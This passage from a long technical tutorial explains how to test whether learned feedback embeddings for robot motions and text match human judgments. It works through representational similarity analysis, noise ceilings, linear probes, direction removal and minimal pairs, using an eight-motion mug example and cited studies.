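2. Build two dissimilarity matrices with the behaviors in the same order, one from people's judgments and one from the distances between the behaviors' points in the embedding.
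3. Correlate the entries above the diagonal. The diagonal compares each behavior with itself, and the entries below it repeat those above.
4. Shuffle the behaviors' labels in one matrix many times to see how high a correlation chance would produce.
5. Compare the correlation with the noise ceiling.

Researchers also have to choose a distance for the embedding (such as one minus the cosine, or the squared straight-line distance) and a correlation coefficient. These choices can change the score, so a published score means little unless the paper reports both.

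### The mug over 28 pairs

In the example of the eight mug motions, one embedding has directions for speed and distance from the laptop but none for tilt. Its coordinates are −1 and +1, so a difference in speed or distance adds 4 to the squared distance between two motions. Pearson correlation ignores scale, so we can divide these squared distances by 4. In people's judgments, speed and distance each add 1 to the squared dissimilarity. Tilt adds 1 if people weigh it as much as the others, and 0.5 if they weigh it half as much.

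| The two motions differ in | Pairs | People, tilt counts equally | People, tilt counts half | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tilt only | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| speed or distance | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| speed or distance, and tilt | 8 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| speed and distance | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| all three | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |

The correlation takes four steps:

1. Find the means over the 28 pairs. The embedding's mean is 1.14. The people's mean is 1.71 if tilt counts equally and 1.43 if it counts half.
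2. Subtract the means, multiply the two deviations for each pair, and add up the products. The sum is 9.14 for equal tilt and 10.29 for half.
3. Add up the squared deviations for each matrix. The embedding's sum is 11.43. The people's sum is 13.71 for equal tilt and 10.86 for half.
4. Divide the sum from step 2 by the square root of the product of the two sums from step 3. This gives 9.14/√(13.71 × 11.43) = 0.73 for equal tilt, and 10.29/√(10.86 × 11.43) = 0.92 for half.

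The embedding scores a high 0.92 even though it has lost one of three dimensions. The loss is obvious only in the four pairs that differ in tilt alone, which the embedding puts at distance zero although people see a difference. These pairs lower the correlation only a little, because it measures how well a straight line relates the two columns. When tilt counts half, the best line is 0.4 + 0.9 × the embedding's distance. For a pair at distance zero, this gives a dissimilarity of 0.4, which is close to the actual 0.5.

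It therefore makes sense to list the pairs of motions that the embedding puts closest together and check whether people can tell them apart. But few pairs recorded in everyday use will differ only in tilt, so researchers may have to create such pairs.

The score also depends on the correlation coefficient. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations, which use only the order of the entries, because there is seldom reason to expect people's dissimilarities to rise linearly with a model's distances. With Spearman's coefficient, the usual choice, the embedding without tilt scores 0.91 when tilt counts half. Kendall's τ_A, which is stricter, compares every pair of entries in the matrix (378 pairs here). It is the number of pairs that both matrices put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by 378. The embedding never reverses an order, but it ties many entries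 that people distinguish, so only 224 pairs are in the same order and it scores 0.59. An embedding that matched people perfectly would score 0.80, because people's matrix also contains ties.

A missing dimension produces ties, so τ_A is the better choice for this purpose. Nili and colleagues simulated noisy data for 12 people and 92 images, then compared the true model with simplified ones that gave many pairs of images the same dissimilarity. Two simplified models significantly outperformed the true one under Spearman's coefficient, but the true model ranked first under τ_A.

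### Could the match be chance?

To test a score, researchers shuffle the names of the behaviors in one matrix, which moves whole rows and columns together, and calculate the correlation again. If few shuffles give a correlation at least as high as the original, the match is unlikely to be due to chance. Eight motions have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, so a computer can try them all.

Shuffling the 28 entries one by one would be a mistake because they aren't independent. Each motion appears in seven of them, so a single oddly placed motion affects all seven. In a course notebook, Luke Chang warns that ignoring this structure when shuffling can make results look more significant than they are. The Mantel test, which shuffles rows and columns together, is more conservative, and Chang considers it too conservative for small samples. Nili and colleagues' software requires at least 20 items for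 this test.

For the mug, with tilt counting half, only 128 of the 40,320 orders reach 0.92, so p = 0.003. The embedding without tilt passes the test easily. The test only rules out the possibility that the embedding's arrangement is unrelated to people's, which Nili and colleagues call a very low bar. They recommend comparing several models.

Two embeddings may both be related to people's judgments, so researchers need a different test to decide which is closer. With 12 or more participants, they can score both embeddings against each person's judgments and test whether the differences favor one embedding. With fewer, they can resample the behaviors and see how often the ranking of the two embeddings changes.

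### The noise ceiling

No embedding can perfectly match the judgments of people who disagree with one another. The noise ceiling estimates the score the true model of their judgments would get, with an upper and a lower bound. Let N be the number of people, and let dₖ be the entries of person k's matrix after subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

- Upper bound: average the matrices of all N people, correlate this average with each dₖ, and take the mean of the N correlations.
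- Lower bound: for each person k, average the matrices of the other N − 1 people and correlate that average with dₖ. Then take the mean of the N correlations.

This version is for Pearson correlation. For Spearman's, researchers first convert each person's entries to ranks. The upper bound is a limit because no single matrix can correlate better with the individuals than the overall average does. The true model would usually score somewhat lower, since the average includes each person's own noise. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that the lower bound avoids this problem but tends to be too low because it uses less data.

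Suppose three people judge the mug motions. Ana cares most about speed, so a difference in speed adds 4 to her squared dissimilarities, while differences in distance and tilt add 1 each. Ben gives the weight of 4 to distance instead, and Carla gives it to tilt. Any two people's judgments correlate at 0.30. Each person's judgments correlate at 0.73 with the average of all three and at 0.37 with the average of the other two, so the noise ceiling runs from 0.37 to 0.73. An embedding without tilt correlates at 0.77 with Ana's judgments, 0.77 with Ben's and 0.07 with Carla's. The mean is 0.53, well inside the range, so a researcher might conclude that no model could clearly do better.

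More participants would correct this. With ten people like each of the three, the upper bound is still 0.73, but the lower bound rises to 0.71, and the embedding's 0.53 is now clearly below it. Even with three participants, the problem would have been visible in the scores for each person, because Carla's 0.07 stands out.

In practice, noise ceilings can be very low. Dima and colleagues' correlations between one person's arrangement of action videos and the average of the others, 0.13 and 0.18, are lower bounds on the ceiling. A model could reach them and still miss a great deal. If the best model reaches a low ceiling, Nili and colleagues advise improving the experiment, since the data can't be used to find the model's remaining faults. If it falls short, researchers should look for a better model. Kabulska and Lingnau's models fell short when they compared people's grouping of actions with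 44 features of the actions. With equal weights, the features correlated with the grouping at only 0.085 (τ_A), significantly above zero but below the noise ceiling. Weighting the features made a significant difference, but the weighted model was still below the ceiling.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

Two systems can have the same distances between items and still respond to different properties. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one network on ordinary photographs in ten categories and another on the same photographs with a single added pixel, whose position revealed the category. The second network learned to rely on the pixel, classifying photographs perfectly with it and at close to chance without it.

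The team placed the pixels so that categories far apart in the first network also had pixels far apart. On photographs with the pixels, the RSA score between the two networks was nearly as high as between two normally trained networks, but it was low on photographs without the pixels. When the pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's distances, the score was much lower even with the pixels present.

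A network that relied entirely on a small patch also matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaques as well as a network trained on ordinary images did. The researchers had again fitted the patch positions to the brain data, and one could object that positions are unlikely to line up this way in practice. In their last study they therefore placed the pixels using only the natural hierarchy of the categories, without brain data. Pixels for faces and bodies were close together, and pixels for inanimate objects were farther away. A network that relied on these pixels matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did.

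This last result is the most worrying for feedback embeddings because properties of behavior also tend to occur together. If the robot's motors whine whenever it moves fast, as in the earlier example, an embedding could respond to the whine instead of the speed. The embedding's distances between the eight mug motions would still match people's perfectly and score 1.00. If researchers then recorded quiet and noisy versions of every motion, and people still judged by speed, distance and tilt with equal weight, the score over the 120 pairs would drop to 0.58.

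Dujmović and colleagues argue that the pattern of distances depends on the test items. So even if a representation is nothing more than its pattern of distances, two systems that match on one set of items may not represent the same things. In the mug example, a robot with quieter motors would break the match, and the comment "move faster" would stop working.

The researchers object to inferring from a high RSA score that two systems work alike, not to RSA itself. They recommend testing on more varied material, adding controlled experiments, and including items on which competing models disagree.

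### One dimension can carry the match

An overall score can also depend heavily on a single dimension. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, using 40 German nouns chosen to be close in meaning but vary in concreteness. Concreteness is how closely a word relates to sensory experience, so "table" is concrete and "justice" is abstract. Forty people picked the odd word out of triplets, together covering all 9,880 possible ones, and later rated each noun's concreteness.

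The dissimilarities from these choices correlated with those from five language models, with correlations ranging from 0.14 (GPT-2) to 0.53 (word2vec). They also correlated at 0.53 with differences in rated concreteness after the team controlled for word frequency, length and spelling, although nobody had mentioned concreteness during the odd-one-out task.

To see how much concreteness contributed to the match, the team removed it from the models. They used other words to learn how each number in an embedding changes with concreteness, subtracted the part that concreteness predicted from the 40 nouns' embeddings, and repeated the RSA. The correlation with people fell by 20.6% on average. For word2vec it fell by 26%, which would take the correlation from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing frequency, length or spelling never lowered a correlation by more than 7.6%.

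Concreteness was therefore the most important of these properties, but about four-fifths of the match remained without it. Other properties of meaning must account for much of that remainder, so the result doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that people and models agree on concreteness "but not on other dimensions". The nouns also favored concreteness, since the team had picked them to vary on it while keeping other aspects of meaning as constant as possible. No participant judged enough triplets to fill a complete matrix, so there is no ordinary noise ceiling to compare the correlation of 0.53 with.

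Still, the experiment identifies a real risk. If recordings of a robot vary mostly in speed, an embedding that captures speed can score well overall even if it represents everything else badly. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, found a related problem. People and five language models rated 766 words from spoken stories on ten dimensions. Overall, the two sets of ratings were about equally useful for predicting how closely listeners' brain activity followed the storyteller's. But the ratings differed systematically, most of all on animacy, emotion and socialness, which probably include qualities like an assistant's tone or a robot's apparent friendliness.

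### Separating the dimensions

One remedy is to choose behaviors in which the dimensions vary independently, as in the eight mug motions. The whine can't stand in for speed if half of the fast motions are quiet. Since researchers can do this only for dimensions they have thought of, they should use varied recordings as well as controlled ones.

Researchers can also use partial correlation to test a dimension they can name. They build a matrix for each candidate dimension, such as tilt, speed and distance. The tilt matrix has a 1 for every pair of behaviors that differs in tilt and a 0 for every other pair, and the others are similar. To test tilt, they use the speed and distance matrices to predict both the tilt matrix and the people's matrix, subtract those predictions, and correlate what is left.

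The plain correlation would be misleading. When tilt counts half, people's matrix correlates with the tilt matrix at only 0.13, because speed and distance account for most of the variation in people's matrix. Removing speed and distance raises the correlation to 1.00. For the embedding without tilt, removing them leaves nothing to correlate with tilt. In a real embedding, some noise would remain, and its correlation with tilt would be close to zero.

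### Reweighting the embedding

A low score has its own ambiguity, since RSA gives every number in the embedding equal weight. An embedding may contain all the right dimensions in the wrong proportions. Kaniuth and Hebart (2021), in *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis*, describe a method that learns the proportions. Ordinary RSA with Pearson correlation calculates the similarity of two items x and y as

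(1/p) Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ

where p is the number of features, meaning the individual numbers in the embedding, and each item's numbers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reweighted version is

(1/p) Σᵢ βᵢxᵢyᵢ

Ridge regression fits the weights βᵢ to predict people's similarity judgments, and cross-validation tests them on held-out data. With squared distances, the corresponding sum is Σᵢ βᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)².

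An earlier paper, *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (2016), reports that reweighted features from an image classifier, VGG16, accounted for 84% of the variance in human similarity judgments. A map made from the resulting predictions looked almost identical to one made from people's judgments. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) describes the same approach, in which the network supplies the features and people's judgments determine only the weights. Kaniuth and Hebart tested it more widely, comparing three image classifiers with both brain recordings and people's arrangements of pictures by similarity, across four sets of 84 to 118 pictures. Reweighting markedly improved the match and changed which classifier matched best.

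For the mug, reweighting separates embeddings that ordinary RSA can't tell apart. Suppose tilt counts as much for people as speed and distance do, and compare four embeddings:

| Embedding | Coordinates (speed, distance, tilt) | Ordinary RSA | After the best reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| no tilt | ±1, ±1, 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| faint tilt | ±1, ±1, ±0.2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| exaggerated speed | ±2, ±1, ±1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
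| same proportions as people | ±1, ±1, ±1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The embedding without tilt and the one with exaggerated speed have the same ordinary score, although only the first lacks a dimension. When tilt is faint, two motions that differ only in tilt have a squared distance of 0.16, compared with 4 for two that differ only in speed. A weight of 25 on tilt makes these distances equal and the match perfect. If tilt is absent, its squared distance is 0 whatever the weight, so reweighting can't recover it.

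In practice, a weight of 25 enlarges any noise in the tilt coordinate along with the signal, so a dimension that is faint enough is no more useful than a missing one. The weights may also fit noise, because a CARP embedding has 2,048 of them and eight behaviors provide only 28 similarities. Researchers should test the weights on whole behaviors left out of the fitting, since each behavior contributes to many similarities.

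Even if reweighting brings no improvement, the embedding may still capture the dimension. The weights can only stretch the embedding along its own axes, and tilt may lie diagonally across several of them. This is why no weights on the two diagonal axes could reproduce Ana and Ben's judgments earlier. Reweighting doesn't help with confounds either, because the embedding that responds to the motor's whine already scores 1.00 on the original motions.

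Kaniuth and Hebart also found that reweighted scores can exceed the ordinary noise ceiling, and they propose a different way to calculate that ceiling. A score above the ordinary ceiling therefore doesn't prove that the embedding is complete.

Both scores are worth reporting. The ordinary score applies when a program uses the distances as they are, for instance to find the motion most similar to one the user liked. In that case, tilt will have little influence if the embedding represents it only faintly. The reweighted score is more relevant to a reward model trained on top of the embedding, since training can give tilt more weight.

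### Procrustes alignment and centered kernel alignment

Two other methods compare whole spaces. One, Procrustes alignment, rotates, reflects and rescales the embedding to bring each behavior as close as possible to the same behavior in the human map, then measures the squared distances that remain. Sanders and colleagues similarly rotated and stretched the models' maps of rock pictures to match human data.

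Centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes the table of dot products between all behaviors in each space, measured from that space's center, and calculates the cosine between the two tables. For people's judgments, the double-centering step of classical MDS produces this table.

| Score for the embedding without tilt | Tilt counts equally | Tilt counts half |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, squared distances and Pearson correlation | 0.73 | 0.92 |
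| CKA | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Procrustes, share of the human map's spread matched | 67% | 80% |

CKA is even more lenient than RSA here. Procrustes is more informative because researchers can see where the error lies. When tilt counts half, the alignment matches speed and distance exactly, and the missing 20% of the spread lies entirely along the human map's tilt axis. But Procrustes requires a good human map, while RSA needs only the table of judgments. If the researchers kept too few dimensions when they drew the map, tilt may be missing from both the map and the embedding.

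### Tests on feedback embeddings

The published evaluations of CARP and of Yang and colleagues' robot embedding don't compare distances between behaviors with people's similarity judgments. It isn't clear whether anyone has since used RSA to make this comparison for a feedback embedding. Qian and Skantze compared their model with people's ratings of how well a response fitted, which doesn't show whether the model and people agree on which stretches of speech are alike.

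Work on image captions comes closer to answering this question. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, embedded written descriptions of photographs with five language models and used RSA to compare the embeddings with people's judgments of how similar the photographs were. Models trained to embed text matched the judgments better than models trained to predict the next word. Embeddings of the descriptions also matched better than features from vision-only models, so language can capture much of what people notice in a picture. The result may not carry over to critiques, because they describe what is good or bad about a behavior rather than what a picture contains.

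The match was best in the models' middle layers. A feedback embedding compares behaviors and comments at its output, so RSA should measure the distances there, even if an earlier layer would score higher.

Such a test would take fairly little work for a robot embedding like Yang and colleagues'. Twenty trajectories would meet the minimum in Nili and colleagues' software and form only 190 pairs, or 1,140 triplets. The test needs no comments, because it uses only the trajectory encoder. If the trajectories varied independently on more than the designers' three or five features, the test could also reveal a missing dimension that the original accuracy tests could not detect.

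## Is one particular dimension in the embedding?

An embedding that has lost tilt can still score 0.92 on RSA, so researchers who want to know about tilt have to test for it by name. "The embedding contains tilt" can mean three things:

- Tilt is *readable* if a simple formula can calculate it from a motion's numbers in the embedding.
- Tilt is *large* if changing it moves a motion far enough to affect distances.
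- Tilt is *used* if the reward model's scores, or the motions that a search returns, depend on it.

For the mug, these can come apart:

| Embedding and reward model | Readable? | Large? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no tilt coordinate | no | no | no |
| faint tilt (±0.2), trained for users who insist on a level mug | yes | no | yes |
| tilt as strong as speed (±1), trained for users who don't mind a tilted mug | yes | yes | no |

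### Reading a dimension with a linear probe

A linear probe uses the same kind of regression that located speed in an MDS map, but it predicts the dimension from a motion's coordinates in the embedding. Researchers freeze the embedding, fit the probe to some of the motions, and use it to predict the tilt of the motions they left out. Even if tilt is faint, with coordinates of ±0.2, the probe can recover it perfectly with a weight of 5. If the embedding has no tilt coordinate, the probe can do no better than predict the average tilt for every motion.

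A probe can also succeed by memorizing. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the embeddings of a language model, ELMo. It also trained them on a control task that gave each word a random part of speech, the same wherever the word occurred, so that a probe could succeed only by memorizing the words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which the paper calls selectivity, is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's success is much weaker evidence that the embedding encodes part of speech.

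Motions don't recur as words do, but their circumstances may. If the robot was filmed at twenty desks, researchers can randomly label each desk "tilted" or "level" and train a probe on those labels. A probe that can learn them is recognizing desks. Researchers can also shuffle the true tilt labels among the motions filmed at the same desk. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both controls for a language model's internal states, with the position in a chain of reasoning in place of the desk. The size of the gap between accuracy on the real and control labels needs some caution, because a control task can be quite unlike the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but gets only one label in Hewitt and Liang's control.

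Another control is to run the same probe on an untrained embedding, produced by the same encoder with random weights. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports this comparison for a network trained to design molecules. A probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one, and no property's score differed by more than 0.036. The information was already in the input, and the random weights preserved it. The same could easily happen with a robot, since the recorded states usually include the gripper's angle, so a probe could find tilt in an untrained embedding too. A reward model can use tilt whether or not training put it there, but if the two embeddings score about the same, researchers can't conclude that the encoder learned tilt from users' comments. If the trained embedding scores lower than the untrained one, training has made tilt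 harder to read.

The most serious problem is correlation between dimensions. Suppose the mug is tilted in 90% of the fast motions and level in 90% of the slow ones. A probe for tilt can then reach 90% accuracy by detecting speed instead, even if the embedding has no tilt coordinate. It will be just as accurate on held-out motions with the same correlation, but its accuracy drops to 50% on the eight mug motions, where tilt and speed are independent. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may rely partly on a correlated dimension even when the right one alone would give 100% accuracy. In the held-out motions, the dimension being tested should therefore vary independently of all the others that researchers can think of, and the motions should preferably come from desks that were not in the probe's training data.

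### SIRL

Bobu and others used a probe of this kind to evaluate a robot embedding before Yang and colleagues published theirs. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, trained the embedding on people's similarity judgments instead of comments. For each triplet, call the two most similar trajectories P₁ and P₂ and the odd one out N. The triplet loss is

max[d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0] + max[d(P₂, P₁) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0]

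where d is the squared distance in the embedding and α is a margin. With α = 1, suppose that P₁ and P₂ have a squared distance of 1, while N is at 4 from P₁ and 1.5 from P₂. The first term is 0 because N is far enough from P₁. The second is 0.5, so training pushes N and P₂ further apart.

To test the embedding, the team froze it, added a linear layer, and trained that layer on 80% of a set of trajectories to predict features whose true values they knew. The feature prediction error is the mean squared error on the other 20%. In simulation there were two environments with four features each:

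- *GridRobot* is a five-by-five grid with two obstacles and a laptop. The features are the distances to these three objects and the angle at which the robot holds a cup.
- *JacoRobot* is a simulated arm at a table with a person and a laptop, and each trajectory consists of 2,037 numbers. The features are the height above the table, how upright the gripper is, the distance from the laptop and the distance from the person.

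Simulated users answered between 100 and 1,000 similarity questions based on these features. With enough answers, SIRL had a lower error in both environments than every alternative: an autoencoder trained without human input, encoders trained on as many pairwise choices as SIRL had similarity judgments, and an encoder with random weights. The random encoder often did better than those pretrained on preferences. In GridRobot, for example, an encoder trained on the choices of 50 simulated users predicted the features worse than the random one. Bobu and colleagues suggest that preferences can teach an encoder features that merely correlate with the choices in the training data, and that starting with this bias is worse than starting from scratch.

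They then recruited ten people, each of whom gave 100 similarity judgments about the simulated arm. The embedding trained on all 1,000 judgments predicted the true features twice as well as the random embedding. It also gave more accurate reward models, even for users whose similarity judgments the team had left out of training.

This study used only two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop, and the team described both to participants beforehand. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they had "almost 'engineered' their internal representation". The result shows that an embedding can learn two features that people have in mind, but not that similarity judgments reveal what people would attend to on their own. The gripper's orientation, which corresponds to the tilt of the mug, was a feature only in simulation.

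The error is also averaged over features, so, like Yang and colleagues' accuracy, it can hide a missing one. Bobu and colleagues suspected that their embedding had entangled the two features in the user study, because it worked slightly better for users whose preferences involved both. Measuring the error separately for each feature, on trajectories where the two vary independently, would help settle this.

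### Measuring its size with minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two behaviors that differ on only one dimension. Motions 7 and 8, for example, differ only in tilt, so the distance between them shows how strongly the embedding represents tilt. If the embedding represents tilt weakly, the two are 0.4 apart, compared with 2 for a pair that differs only in speed.

A simulator can produce exact minimal pairs. A real arm never repeats a motion perfectly, so researchers should also record each motion several times and measure the distance between repetitions. If repetitions are typically 0.5 apart, a distance of 0.4 between a single pair of motions that differ in tilt could come from that variation alone.

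But random differences point in all directions, whereas the differences due to tilt should point roughly the same way. Researchers can average the differences over many pairs and check whether new pairs agree with the average. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) applies this method to a language model, using 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts, including deception. The sentences in each pair differed in the concept but were as similar as possible in length, structure and phrasing. For each concept, the resulting direction classified all 20 held-out pairs correctly.

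Minimal pairs are harder to make with stories, because a writer who makes a passage funnier will probably also change its length or pace. It's worth asking readers which version is funnier and what else has changed, and discarding pairs where they notice another difference.

Where minimal pairs aren't available, researchers can reverse the probe and predict the embedding from the dimension. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) defines reverse predictivity as the share of the embedding's total variance that the dimension accounts for. Faint tilt (±0.2) accounts for only 2%, the same as its coverage in the earlier example, although an ordinary probe predicts it perfectly. Even speed accounts for only 49%, because the embedding also encodes distance. The paper recommends dividing this share by the highest share any single direction could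 account for, which gives 100% for speed and 4% for tilt.

In a simulation with two known true dimensions, ordinary probes recovered both almost perfectly from a trained network and from a random one. The reverse score was 0.99 for the trained network and about 0.2 for the random one. It was 0.78 for a network trained without a penalty on large weights, so a dimension's size depends partly on a technical choice unrelated to people.

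### Testing use by removing the direction

A program may ignore a dimension that is both readable and large. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that probes could easily read the instruction from the internal states of robot policies that take instructions in words. Yet on one set of tasks, one of these policies, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 96.0% of the time with a blank instruction, compared with 99.2% with the instruction present. On another set, a blank instruction cut success from 98.8% to 12.0%. Grant and colleagues attribute this to the policies relying on the instruction mainly when the scene doesn't reveal the goal.

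To test whether a reward model uses tilt, researchers can remove tilt from the embedding and see whether the predictions change. Let v be the direction of tilt, scaled to length 1, and μ the average embedding. The edited embedding of a motion is

φ′ = φ − [(φ − μ) · v] v

This gives every motion the average value along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. If users always choose a level mug and the reward model has learned this, its accuracy on the 16 pairs that differ in tilt should fall from 100% to about 50%. When the program searches for a motion, researchers can count how often it returns a different one after this change.

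Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a test of this type for the language model BERT. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase 85% of the time, while always guessing the more common answer would be right 59% of the time. When the team removed this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose slightly, from 94.1% to 94.2%. When they instead removed part-of-speech information, accuracy fell to 12.3%. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy did not indicate how much BERT relied on the property.

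The experiment needs two controls. One is to remove the same number of random directions, because any damage to an embedding can change predictions. The other is to give the program the true values of the dimension again, retrain its last step and see whether performance recovers. If it doesn't, the edit also removed something else.

These controls exposed a weakness in the original method, which trained one probe after another and removed each probe's directions. For parts of speech, it removed 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 585 random ones was enough to lower accuracy to 56.5%. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) removed only the 45 directions between the average embeddings of the different parts of speech. Accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% for 45 random directions. It rose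 to 96.8% when they gave the model the true parts of speech. For a dimension with two values, such as tilted and level, their method removes a single direction.

### Which direction to remove

A probe's weights also define a direction, but it can be the wrong one to remove. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for speed (+1 for fast, −1 for slow) and one for tilt (+1 for tilted, −1 for level), and a reward model uses the speed coordinate alone as its score. Because most of the fast motions in its training data were tilted, a probe for tilt has learned the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction changes the score of a fast, tilted motion from 1 to 0.16 and that of a fast, level one from 1 to 1.12. The scores now depend on tilt, and a researcher who saw them change would wrongly conclude that the reward model had used tilt. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this failure with text classifiers.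 Using the average difference over minimal pairs avoids it because speed is the same within each pair.

Noise can also mislead a probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that the weight a probe gives to each principal component of the embedding is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of items and λ the strength of the ridge penalty. Take 100 motions and a component with a variance of 0.0001. Its covariance with tilt might be 0.001 by pure chance, which gives it a weight of 10 if λ = 0. A real tilt component with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 gets only 0.5, so the probe's direction consists almost entirely of noise. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.10 and 0.50.

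Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2's knowledge of when people were born. They replaced one person's position along a probe's direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed accordingly. The probe without a penalty predicted birth years most accurately, but swapping values along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along the best ridge probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1. They recommend choosing the ridge penalty λ by the result of the intervention rather than the probe's accuracy.

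If the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, w · φ + b, no experiment is needed, because removing v changes the reward by exactly −(w · v)[(φ − μ) · v]. But Yang and colleagues' reward model is a neural network, and calculated contributions can be misleading inside one. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) calculated the contribution of each component in two reward models for AI assistants, then compared it with the effect of swapping that component between a better and a worse answer. The average rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03. Nadaf's software can also add increasing amounts of a direction and plot the reward, which would show whether the reward rises steadily as the mug becomes more level.

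Researchers should decide in advance what evidence would show that a dimension is "used." *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) requires that a probe can read the property, that removing it reliably lowers performance, that random removal lowers it less, and that the result survives a correction for multiple tests. The correction matters when researchers test many dimensions. Without it, testing 28 irrelevant dimensions at the 5% level would produce 1.4 false positives on average.

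### Does the comment point the right way?

A feedback embedding puts comments in the same space as behaviors, so the comment vectors have to be tested too. Even if the trajectory encoder captures tilt perfectly, the program can't respond to "keep the mug level" unless the comment's vector points from tilted motions toward level ones. Yang and colleagues' accuracy measure uses the sign of ψ(c) · (φ(B) − φ(A)) for all features together. The same formula can test one dimension if A and B are a minimal pair and c is a comment about that dimension. It also works for CARP, where "this is boring" should have a higher similarity to the duller of two versions of a passage.

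The sign alone is not enough. Let the coordinates be speed, distance and levelness, with levelness faint at ±0.2. Suppose "keep the mug level" has the vector (−0.6, 0, 0.8), which leans toward "slower" because the people who complained about tilt in the training data often complained about speed too. The comment gets all four minimal pairs for tilt right. But suppose the robot has just performed motion 6 (fast, far, tilted) and looks for a better one:

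| Candidate | What changes | Agreement with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| motion 5 (fast, far, level) | tilt | 0.32 |
| motion 2 (slow, far, tilted) | speed | 1.20 |
| motion 1 (slow, far, level) | both | 1.52 |

The program chooses motion 1, which is level but needlessly slow. If motion 1 weren't available, it would choose motion 2 and leave the mug tilted. The comment ranks 12 of the 16 pairs that differ in tilt correctly, because it fails whenever the level motion is also the faster one. Researchers should therefore compare the comment with minimal pairs for every dimension. Here its cosine is 0.8 with the change from tilted to level and 0.6 with the change from fast to slow, but the second should be close to zero.

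The test needs paraphrases ("hold the cup upright") and opposites ("tilt the mug more"), preferably in wording absent from training. Opposites matter because language encoders often place them close together. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that probes could recognize antonyms in a language model, although cosine similarity was a poor guide to them. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose text embeddings also fail a simple test of negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that in models that embed images and text together, adding "not" moved a text's vector by 31% of its length in a fairly consistent direction, so the encoders did register the word. The paper attributes the models' failures on negation to the way they use similarity. "Not a" worked better than "no", with an alignment of 0.65 compared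 with 0.53.

The pattern of errors helps locate a fault. If "keep the mug level" and "tilt the mug more" both point toward level motions, the language encoder has captured that the comments are about tilt but not which direction they mean. If a few paraphrases fail and the rest work, the problem is the wording. If a probe can easily recover tilt from the trajectory embeddings but no comment's embedding aligns with it, the trajectory encoder has captured the dimension and the language encoder hasn't learned to map comments to it.

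### When a test finds nothing

Exact minimal pairs give the strongest negative result. If the encoder maps motions 7 and 8 to the same point, no program that receives only the embedding can distinguish them.

A failed probe is weaker evidence. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than comparable linear probes did. In the mug example, an embedding could have a coordinate that is +1 for motions that are slow and level or fast and tilted, and −1 for the others. A linear probe for tilt would fail completely, even though this coordinate and speed together determine the tilt. A neural-network reward model could learn to use the coordinate, but no single comment vector could mean "keep the mug level", because leveling the mug raises the coordinate for slow motions and lowers it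 for fast ones. In a space that works by adding comments to trajectories, a failed linear probe therefore indicates a real defect, even if the information is there.

If removing a direction has no effect, the reward model may be ignoring tilt or reading it from elsewhere in the embedding. Researchers can train a new probe on the edited embedding, and if it still finds tilt, the removal was incomplete. Even if the probe fails, the model may still use the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping some of an image model's internal states between images changed its count of objects, although probes could read little about the count from those states.

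The experiment may also have been too small to detect tilt. Researchers can check this by planting a known signal, adding a small amount of an arbitrary direction to the embedding of every level motion and subtracting it from that of every tilted one. They then reduce the amount until the probe no longer finds the signal. They can report that any linear trace of tilt is probably weaker than the smallest signal the probe found, which is more informative than "not found".

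### How many behaviors and raters?

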